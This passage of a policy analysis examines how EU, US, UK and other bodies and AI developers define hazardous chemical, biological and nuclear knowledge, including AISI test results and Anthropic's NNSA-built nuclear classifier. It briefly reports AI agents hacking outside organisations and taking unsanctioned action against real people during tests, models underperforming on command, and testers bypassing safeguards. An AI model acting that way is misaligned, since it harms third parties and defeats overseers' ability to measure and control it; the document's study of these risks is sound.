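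They also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, in which a company reserves the right to proceed with more capable models if a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. A company could already cite DeepSeek-V3.1 as such a release. The AI Office stressed that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. The clauses matter for hazardous knowledge because they allow a competitor's lax standards to change what a careful company considers acceptable.

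### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's rules applied to new models from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so the Code had no penalties behind it for its first year. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself and order corrections. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

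The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which requires them to assess and reduce such risks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the subjects of the requests as cybersecurity, safety and copyright. CBRN safeguards could fall under either the Article 55 questions or the safety heading.

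The first known investigation concerns a different risk. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment, and *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the law's reach. The outcome may show how strictly the AI Office interprets the Code, but it will not settle how much biology or chemistry a company must restrict.

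Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that cyber risks were a possible place to start. But she warned against neglecting biological risks just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred. Hacking failures are frequent and often public, so a regulator that waits for incidents will learn much more about hacking than about weapons, where a single serious failure could be a catastrophe.

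Staffing limits what the AI Office can do. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 38 on the AI safety team and 34 on the regulation and compliance team. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36. Either way, a few dozen people cover all four specified risks across every major developer. The Commission has requested 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. At its current size, the office can question a company's definitions but would struggle to write its own for four fields of weapons science.

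### GovAI on biological risk

*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that companies keep "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks, document them and report them to the AI Office. GovAI has ties to the system it criticises. Markus Anderljung, one of the Code's vice-chairs, came from GovAI, and SecureBio (2026) lists GovAI as a member of a consortium that the AI Office has hired to monitor CBRN risks. These ties give GovAI an interest in more evaluation work, but little reason to belittle the Code.

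The discretion causes three difficulties for the regulator. Companies use different methods, points of comparison and reporting formats, so nobody can easily tell which model poses the greater biological risk. Their evaluations concentrate on the standard public version of a model and cover other versions, such as those for approved scientists, less consistently. The AI Office also knows little about how companies notice new biological risks, before or after release, and report them to someone who can act.

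GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five:

- evaluate the biological risks of versions that companies offer through trusted-access programmes;
- set up processes for monitoring models after release, escalating problems and reporting incidents;
- report how well safeguards against biological misuse perform, including under attack;
- attach a named response to each capability threshold;
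- report biological uplift in a standard format.

The first of these addresses a gap, because an evaluation of only the public version would reveal little about what Anthropic's vetted life scientists, for example, can get from their version. The fourth would make thresholds harder to reinterpret once a model has crossed them, because the company would have committed in advance to a particular safeguard.

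Standard reporting may be harder than it sounds, because a common format will produce comparable numbers only if companies also agree on what they are measuring. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, an earlier GovAI report (Sudarshan and Righetti, 2026), found no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare between models.

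The five priorities would make the companies' decisions about which biology is hazardous easier to see and compare, rather than have the AI Office make those decisions itself. That aim is more modest and perhaps more realistic for an office of this size. Companies could adopt some of the recommendations now, while others depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code.

### Biological models such as ESM3

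The CBRN category applies only to general-purpose models, which may not include some of the AI systems most relevant to biology. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3, from the American company EvolutionaryScale, works with the sequences, structures and functions of proteins and can propose new proteins. It can do many different things with proteins but little else, so it is unclear whether it meets the definition.

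The Commission's guidelines make ESM3 less likely to count as a general-purpose AI model. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* points to the criterion in paragraph 17, under which a model must use more than 10^23 floating-point operations in training and be able to generate language, or produce images or video from text. ESM3's developers used roughly ten times that much computation to train its largest version, but a protein model produces none of these outputs. The criterion is only indicative, so a regulator could still argue that ESM3 is general enough to qualify.

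Tech Policy Press argues that this test contradicts the Act's evident concern with biological danger. The Act lists inputs and outputs such as biological sequences among its criteria for identifying models with systemic risk, but these criteria apply only to models that already count as general-purpose. ESM3's training compute is also well below 10^25 operations, the threshold above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, so the Commission would have to designate it individually.

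*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) compares the protein model's abilities with the chain of steps that leads to biological harm. It concludes that it would be desirable for the providers of ESM3 and similar models to have the obligations attached to this classification, which would require them to assess and reduce dual-use risks. This is mainly an argument about what the law ought to achieve. The case for exclusion is at least as strong on the wording alone, since a reading of "general-purpose" that includes a protein model might also include many other specialised scientific tools whose makers have no such risks to manage.

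The gap can leave developers to choose the restrictions themselves. ESM3's developers decided which viral data to leave out of training. If the model falls outside the Act, the Act did not require them to define tiers, bring in outside evaluators or explain their choice to the AI Office. Because models like ESM3 cannot refuse requests, removing data is one of the few safeguards that remain when they are shared, but the Code gives no biological example of it.

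### California, New York and China

Two American states and China have written comparable categories. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with its own definition of "critical harm", and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that closely follow California's law. In China, a national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025 as non-binding guidance.

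| Text | CBRN wording | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Enabling CBRN attacks or accidents | No figure |
| California, SB 53 | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon, where the model caused or materially enabled the harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |
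| China, Framework 2.0 | Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | No figure |

The American texts give figures where the European one says "significantly", but those figures measure the harm rather than the knowledge, so an engineer still has to guess whether an answer about fermentation could contribute to 50 deaths. "Expert-level assistance" is also a stricter standard than the European wording, because a model that tutored a beginner past the first obstacles might lower the barriers to entry without giving expert-level help. As in Europe, the company sets the thresholds, and SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the ones it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

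California's law has one rule about knowledge itself, which excludes risks from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than this kind of AI model. The definition therefore doesn't cover a textbook passage that a chatbot repeats. A synthesis of facts from 20 papers is harder to classify, for the same reason as the article in the *Progressive* case. The EU's CBRN entry has no such exclusion, although a company could consider public availability when judging whether a model significantly lowers the barriers.

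The Chinese framework comes closest to defining knowledge as the hazard, because it treats the spread of knowledge about weapons as a danger in its own right. Its category includes missiles but omits radiological weapons. The framework notes that developers train models on broad collections of text that include basic theory about these weapons. It warns that extremists could use a model, especially one able to search outside documents, to acquire the knowledge and ability to make them. The first version, from 2024, advised developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from training.

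That advice goes further than the EU Code, which mentions filtering but does not connect it to weapons. But the 2024 text did not specify which data are sensitive, so a Chinese developer following it would have to decide that for itself, just as a European developer would.

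## Capability findings: testing by the American and British government institutes

European and Californian rules let companies set their own capability thresholds. Companies test whether their models have reached these thresholds, and two government institutes, CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain, also test models for chemical and biological risk, often before release. The institutes' findings can influence what a company restricts, although neither institute writes the company's rules.

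### Access to a model without its safeguards

When a model refuses a question, testers can't tell whether it could have answered correctly, so they want a version that will answer. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the American centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers can measure such a model's capabilities and separately try to get past the safeguards on the version the public will use.

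The private evaluator SecureBio has also had this kind of access. For a week in April 2026, it had two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. The versions beat every human expert score on SecureBio's knowledge tests, but the results were less conclusive on tasks the model had to carry out as an agent. Governments can add staff with security clearances, who know things about weapons that a private evaluator may not be allowed to learn.

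Testing powerful models is also risky. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute has since tightened the security of its evaluations.

### UK AISI's chemical and biological tests

Britain has published the more detailed results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. The institute's methods range from question sets that software can grade to studies in which people attempt a task with a model's help.

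The biology and chemistry question sets each contain more than 280 open-ended questions, on tasks such as designing an experiment or reading the output of a computational tool. People with PhDs or comparable experience scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. In biology, models scored about 40 percent lower than these experts in 2022 and overtook them in early 2024. By 2025, the best models scored roughly 61 percent, about 60 percent higher than the experts. Much of the knowledge these questions test would be equally useful to a drug company and to someone planning harm.

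Longer tasks more closely resemble hazardous work. In one, the institute asks a model to write a protocol, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for a dual-use procedure. An automated judge scores the protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means it lacks at least one essential component. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and the institute checked a selection of them in a laboratory. Models also gave advice on failing experiments that was up to 90 percent better than human experts' advice. They were weaker at designing plasmids, the small circles of DNA that genetic engineers use. They could find the necessary sequences online but often failed to assemble them correctly.

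The result most relevant to uplift comes from a study in which non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Those with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which is a common misreading of odds. If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 1 to 9, and multiplying those by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 34 percent for the AI group, or 3.4 times as high. If half the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be about 82 percent, only 1.6 times as high. The odds ratio alone cannot distinguish between these cases, and the difference might matter a great deal to a regulator.

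Writing a protocol is also easier than carrying it out. The randomised trial of beginners in the laboratory was inconclusive, but the institute's own laboratory work points towards uplift. Transformer reports that the institute's internal studies found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to AI. The institute had not published most of that behavioural research when the *Frontier AI Trends Report* appeared, so outsiders could not work out why the findings differed.

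Low scores are weaker evidence than high ones. The UK AI Security Institute says it may generally underestimate what models can do, and in 2026 it found that letting AI agents use more computing power changed their measured abilities. It has also shown that some models can deliberately underperform when told to, though by late 2025 it had seen no evidence of models trying this unprompted.

All these figures describe models released up to October 2025, well before Fable 5. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's published tests of named models have mostly concerned hacking. Its latest work on biology, published in October, is about safeguards for specialised tools. The institute found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but further training could undo the effect. It also tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools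 from limited information. If they can, a developer gains little by restricting access to the original.

### CAISSI's two renamings and its remit

The American centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and made it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

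The second change followed a decision to rename artificial intelligence. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reported in September that President Trump would do so officially, while also backing self-regulation by the industry. Federal agencies adopted "super intelligence", or SI, though some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). By mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

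The centre's unclassified evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks", which include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. "Demonstrable" presumably means that a test can reveal the risk, which would exclude more speculative dangers. NIST also expects the centre to help secure American dominance of international standards and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The centre could therefore end up opposing a foreign rule meant to reduce the biological risks it measures.

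The list of examples does not include nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, which controls Restricted Data, handles most questions about them. An unclassified test would be awkward here, because marking a model's answer about weapon design as correct might confirm a secret. The centre's remit instead includes coordinating with the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

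### Agreements with developers and the TRAINS Taskforce

The centre depends on voluntary agreements with companies. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. These gave the government access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the testing. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the centre has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

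Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. That total covers all kinds of evaluation, so it does not show how many concerned biology or chemistry. On the same day, Microsoft also began a partnership with UK AISI to test high-risk capabilities and safeguards. Google DeepMind had expanded its partnership with UK AISI in December 2025.

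The May agreements also support testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* went further and reported that the models "will be tested" there. Either arrangement is hard to reconcile with a remit for unclassified evaluations, unless other agencies do the classified testing.

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce brings in those agencies. The centre has chaired it since it was founded in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. Their work includes developing tests, assessing risks together and trying to break models'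 safeguards. The taskforce's founding subjects include radiological and nuclear security, which are not in the centre's own list of examples.

Through the TRAINS taskforce, government specialists can influence what companies consider dangerous without issuing a rule. A weapons scientist at a national laboratory might suggest a test that the centre's staff would not have thought of, and a company might then learn that its model does well on it. The taskforce's members regularly give feedback on evaluations, but the public descriptions of TRAINS do not cover how much of that feedback reaches developers.

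The centre is small for such a broad task. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Former officials also told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

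### Who sees the results

The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies until December 2025. The Trends Report made results public, but it combines them across models and avoids comparing developers. The institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. This is sensible, since a list of the dangerous tasks that each model does well would help a malicious user choose a model. But withholding the details also prevents outside scientists from judging whether the tasks are really dangerous.

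American results have become harder to find. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The centre still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released after the reported order, and another with UK AISI on the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, also a Chinese model. Such reports give the American public no information about what American models can do in biology.

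The government has also declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, even though it reached an agreement in September with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

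More openness would not remove every obstacle. Bengio and colleagues describe legal and secrecy constraints on research into these weapons. Testers who use harmless substitute tasks have to argue that success at them predicts success at the real ones. The specialists best placed to judge that argument may be unable to explain their reasoning, because it draws on classified knowledge.

### What findings have changed

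In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described "concrete security improvements" they had made after research and evaluations by the American centre and UK AISI, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). Because the companies published these accounts themselves, they are good evidence that companies change their safeguards in response to what government testers find. However, NIST was also promoting its own centre, and it describes the work as identifying security problems.

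Fixing a security problem makes an existing restriction harder to evade. If testers find a way to make a chatbot answer questions that its classifier should block, the company can repair the classifier without adding to its list of restricted topics. But if they found that the model gave dangerous help on a subject the rules didn't cover, the company would have to decide whether to count that subject as hazardous and restrict it. The "security improvements" that NIST mentions fit the first case more naturally.

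UK AISI's figures suggest that some safeguards are getting stronger. For certain kinds of malicious request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to bypass one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier. They still found weaknesses in every system they tested. Government testing may not have caused the improvement, because companies also run their own tests and had other reasons to strengthen their safeguards.

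The institutes' role in release decisions is advisory. UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. The British institute calls its continuing work with both companies voluntary. A developer that receives a worrying result can delay the model, strengthen its safeguards or decide that its own threshold has not been reached.

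The US government has acted more forcefully in one case, when Anthropic had to suspend access to a model that the Congressional Research Service describes as "showing advanced cyber capabilities". The case is therefore weak evidence of whether a finding on biology or chemistry would bring a similar response.

### Measuring uplift and defining hazardous knowledge

Measuring whether a model gives uplift is different from defining which knowledge is hazardous. The British test on virus protocols, for example, found a 4.7-fold increase in a beginner's odds of success, but a company with that result must still decide whether the increase is "significant". It must then choose between blocking that one technique, blocking all of virology, and answering only verified scientists. Anthropic's rewrite of Fable 5's biology rules within months of the model's release shows how wide the choice is.

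Still, an institute's choice of what to measure partly defines which knowledge counts as hazardous. By testing whether beginners can write protocols for recovering a virus, UK AISI marks that skill as a concern. A developer whose model does well on the test then has a reason to write rules about the skill. The lack of such a reason for untested subjects may explain why so many companies missed the same high-risk theme in BioTIER.

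Testers also need some idea of the hazard before they can tell whether a test captures it. NIST uses the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. It gives the example of a benchmark that measures accuracy on mathematics problems but that people cite as evidence of mathematical reasoning. Biology questions have the same weakness when used to measure weapons risk, because a model might answer all of them and still be little help to an attacker whose main difficulty was obtaining materials.

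The American centre is working on common methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance on tests that software runs and grades. On 24 November 2026 the centre also sought comments on a draft about measuring uplift. The comment period runs until 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Shared methods could reduce the difficulty of comparing companies' results, which was one of the problems GovAI identified in Europe, but someone would still have to choose the harmful task and decide how much uplift is too much.

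The US government has decided to set the threshold for hacking itself. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, calls for a classified benchmark to determine which models count as "covered frontier models" because of their cyber capabilities. Developers that volunteer give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that independent, federally funded research centres assess the models, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. The order creates no equivalent threshold for biology or chemistry, where companies continue to set their own.

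British government researchers have come closer to defining hazardous biology in an experiment. *Deep Ignorance* has ten authors, seven of whom list UK AISI as an affiliation. To build their filter, O'Brien and colleagues had to decide which documents counted as dual-use biology. They also had to choose questions to test whether the filtered model lacked that knowledge. They were therefore defining the hazard as well as measuring it, though no developer has to use their filter.

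## A jointly built indicator list: the US nuclear agency and Anthropic

Besides testing Anthropic's models, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) gave the company a list of signs that a conversation may concern nuclear weapons development. Anthropic built a classifier from the list. This is the clearest known case of a public body supplying the working definition that a developer's safeguard relies on.

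### From testing Claude to writing a list

In April 2024, the NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, which means trying to make the model produce information it should withhold. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading AI model in a top secret environment. Testers in such an environment can ask questions that draw on classified facts and judge whether the answers are right. The pilot later moved to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

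After a year of these tests, the two sides started work on a safeguard. The NNSA drew on its red-teaming to prepare what Anthropic calls "a carefully curated set of nuclear risk indicators". The indicators are meant to separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic's staff.

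Sharing at that level probably meant that the agency had to leave out any indicator that would itself give away a secret, or word it more vaguely. Anthropic's engineers may also have to take some entries on trust, because the reasons for them could be classified.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier. Checking it was difficult because the NNSA could not reveal classified information and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they used invented prompts. The NNSA supplied examples, which Anthropic used to generate hundreds of test cases. Anthropic ran the classifier on these and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels of harmful or benign. Anthropic made changes in response and repeated the process.

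In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier was already monitoring some of Claude's traffic as an "experimental addition" to its safeguards. The NNSA had written the list and had checked the labels only on invented prompts. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the agency chose how much traffic to monitor or what should happen to users whose conversations the classifier flags.

### The test results

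Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries in preliminary testing and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. The test set contained more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first reported the remaining 5.2 percent as the share of benign conversations that the classifier labelled harmful, then corrected this to the share of harmful conversations that it labelled benign. The correction is right. If the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the hazardous prompts, it missed the other 5.2 percent, and a test with no false positives cannot have flagged any harmless prompts.

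Anthropic's text does not give the number of hazardous and harmless prompts, but the percentages allow a good estimate. All the errors were missed hazardous prompts, and they made up 3.8 percent of the whole set and 5.2 percent of the hazardous prompts. About 73 percent of the set must therefore have been hazardous (3.8 divided by 5.2). In a set of 300, that is roughly 220 hazardous prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 harmless ones.

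This mix makes the 96 percent accuracy figure nearly useless for judging performance on real traffic, where almost every conversation is harmless. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 were concerning, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9 percent accurate.

The repeated checking is another reason for caution. If Anthropic used the same prompts to improve the classifier and to score it, the score would be too high. New prompts in the final round would have avoided this, but Anthropic does not say whether it used them.

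### How many flags would be correct

The share of flags that are correct depends on the rate of concerning conversations (r), the detection rate (d) and the false-positive rate (f), which is the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags by mistake.

Share of flags that are correct = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Suppose that the classifier screens 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects and that 100 of them, or one in 1,000, are truly concerning. That rate is an assumption for the sake of the example. With a detection rate of 94.8 percent, the classifier would correctly flag about 95 of the 100. The number of mistaken flags varies enormously with the false-positive rate:

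| False-positive rate | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 3.7% | 95 | 3,696 | 2.5% |

Anthropic's test result is compatible with every row. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations would have a 45 percent chance of classifying 80 harmless prompts without a mistake (0.99 multiplied by itself 80 times). The last row is about the highest rate that is plausible given the test result, since a classifier with a false-positive rate of 3.7 percent would have only a 5 percent chance of a perfect score. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1 percent, Anthropic would have needed around 3,000 harmless prompts and no errors.

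The detection rate is much better established. With about 220 hazardous prompts, its 95 percent confidence interval is about 91 to 97 percent, and a change within that range would barely affect the table. The assumed rate of concerning conversations matters more. If one conversation in 10,000 were concerning, a false-positive rate of 1 percent would leave fewer than one flag in 100 correct.

These results apply to real conversations only if those resemble the invented ones, and Anthropic found that real conversations were "more complex and surprising". When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. The false-positive rate in real use is therefore above zero, and it probably rises whenever nuclear weapons are in the news, because many more people ask innocent questions about them.

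Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second step, where another tool has more context because it summarises several flagged conversations at once. Anthropic describes this step as successful but gives no error rates for it. If it cleared 99 percent of the mistaken flags in the third row and kept all the correct ones, about 90 percent of the remaining flags would be right. But if it also wrongly cleared one in 20 correct flags, the two steps together would detect only about 90 percent of the concerning conversations.

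Anthropic also reports that the classifier flagged prompts from some of the company's own red-teamers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and did not know it was running. This shows that the classifier worked outside the original test, but such prompts are probably easier to detect than those of someone disguising a weapons project as coursework.

A high share of mistaken flags would be more tolerable in the nuclear classifier than in Fable 5's biology classifier, which sends flagged requests to a weaker model. Anthropic presents the nuclear classifier as a monitoring tool, so a mistake mainly leads to extra review and intrudes on an innocent user's privacy. If the company used it to block answers, nuclear engineering students would notice its errors immediately.

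### Why nuclear knowledge is the easiest case

The NNSA could write an authoritative list partly because the US government has a legal monopoly on much of the relevant knowledge, which it controls as Restricted Data. The government also employs the people who understand it. Lawrence Livermore, one of the national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, has nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). A private company could hire retired weapons scientists, but they would still be bound by secrecy.

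The sensitive knowledge is also fairly compact. Governments worked out much of it decades ago, and few civilian jobs require it. A reactor engineer, a radiologist or a student of arms control can usually work well without knowing how to design a warhead. A classifier that flagged detailed questions about weapon design would therefore hinder few legitimate users.

No agency has a comparable position in biology, where universities, hospitals and companies produce most of the knowledge and publish it. Governments have biodefence specialists, and the National Institutes of Health belong to the TRAINS taskforce, but much of the expertise is outside government. For the biological tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) credits private organisations such as Deloitte, SecureBio and Signature Science. In one test, the model designed genetic sequences, and Anthropic compared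 its results with those of 57 people from the "leading edge" of the American labour market for machine learning in biology. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had been collecting those human results since 2018.

A biological list would also affect far more people. Including common techniques for growing and storing microbes would flag thousands of ordinary laboratories, but omitting them would miss much of what a weapons project needs. An agency could still write a useful list of narrow topics, as SecureBio did for the top tier of BioTIER, but it would have to defend each entry to scientists who know the subject as well as its own staff. The NNSA faces little such challenge, which makes its list easier to produce and harder for outsiders to correct.

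Restricting nuclear knowledge may achieve less than restricting biological knowledge, though, because knowledge is not the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, held workshops on the subject in 2025 with a Vienna research centre on disarmament. The resulting update, *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), identifies access to high-quality nuclear material as the main bottleneck. This material is scarce and heavily guarded, whereas a small sample of microbes can be grown into a larger supply.

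The workshop experts considered theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear facilities the most serious dangers. They worried that a model could assemble scattered public facts about a site, its supply chain or its staff into a plan of attack. Such a conversation might contain no weapons science, so a list of indicators for weapons development could easily miss it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that it is harder in the nuclear field than in biology or chemistry to identify knowledge that is harmful in isolation from threats to physical infrastructure. The workshops focused on facilities and materials because research on the weapons themselves would have required highly classified information.

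The NNSA's list therefore covers the part of nuclear risk that the government can define most easily. Much of the sensitive information about the security of power stations and stored material is specific to one country and one facility, so developers would have to obtain it from many sources rather than a single agency.

### The "security theater" objection

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and is sceptical of the classifier. In WIRED's article on it, she called Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and "security theater". She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

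A model may be dangerous even without access to secrets, because it can combine public facts. The government worried about a journalist doing this in the 1979 *Progressive* case, and a model can do it on a far larger scale.

Anthropic also justifies the work by saying that it needs to monitor dangerous technical knowledge closely as models become more capable. By that reasoning, the company should have a classifier ready before a model becomes useful to a weapons programme, even if Claude 3 Sonnet was not useful to one.

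These replies show that the classifier could be useful, but not that Claude posed a nuclear danger when Anthropic introduced the classifier. The NNSA's test results are secret, so an outsider cannot tell whether the agency found that Claude gave real help or found nothing and wrote the list as a precaution. The workshops' conclusion about nuclear material gives Khlaaf some support, since a user who learned weapon design from a model would still lack that material, which is the hardest thing to obtain. Even so, monitoring a small number of conversations is a modest precaution against a very large harm. The greater risk is that people will take the 96 percent figure as proof that the problem is solved.

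### The partnership in 2026

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Agencies had six months to phase it out. Axios reported that Claude was then available at two Energy Department laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying in March that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses" of the company's technology. Neither the department nor Anthropic appears to have announced the review's outcome for the classifier work.

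The order did not necessarily affect the classifier, which runs on Anthropic's systems and does not require any agency to use Claude. Anthropic already had the list and could keep applying it. But without the NNSA, the company would have no comparable way to update the indicators or check new labels. The original list was informed by red-teaming of models from 2024, which were much weaker than Fable 5.

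Anthropic's policy has meanwhile dropped its threshold for nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the company still had capability thresholds for all four CBRN fields. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect in July, the weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. The company had published a complete rewrite of the policy on 24 February, three days before the president's order. If that rewrite removed the nuclear threshold, the order cannot have been the cause.

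The June system card follows the same pattern. Its summary of weapons risks covers only chemistry and biology, and the new classifiers Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 do not include a nuclear one. The older nuclear classifier may still be running as part of general monitoring, but the nuclear field no longer has its own threshold in Anthropic's policy, even though public bodies have gone further in defining hazardous knowledge there than in any other field.

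Other developers do not appear to have announced that they use the NNSA's indicators. Anthropic promised in 2025 to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. But Anthropic offered a blueprint for building similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA", so another developer might still need its own arrangement with the agency to obtain the list.

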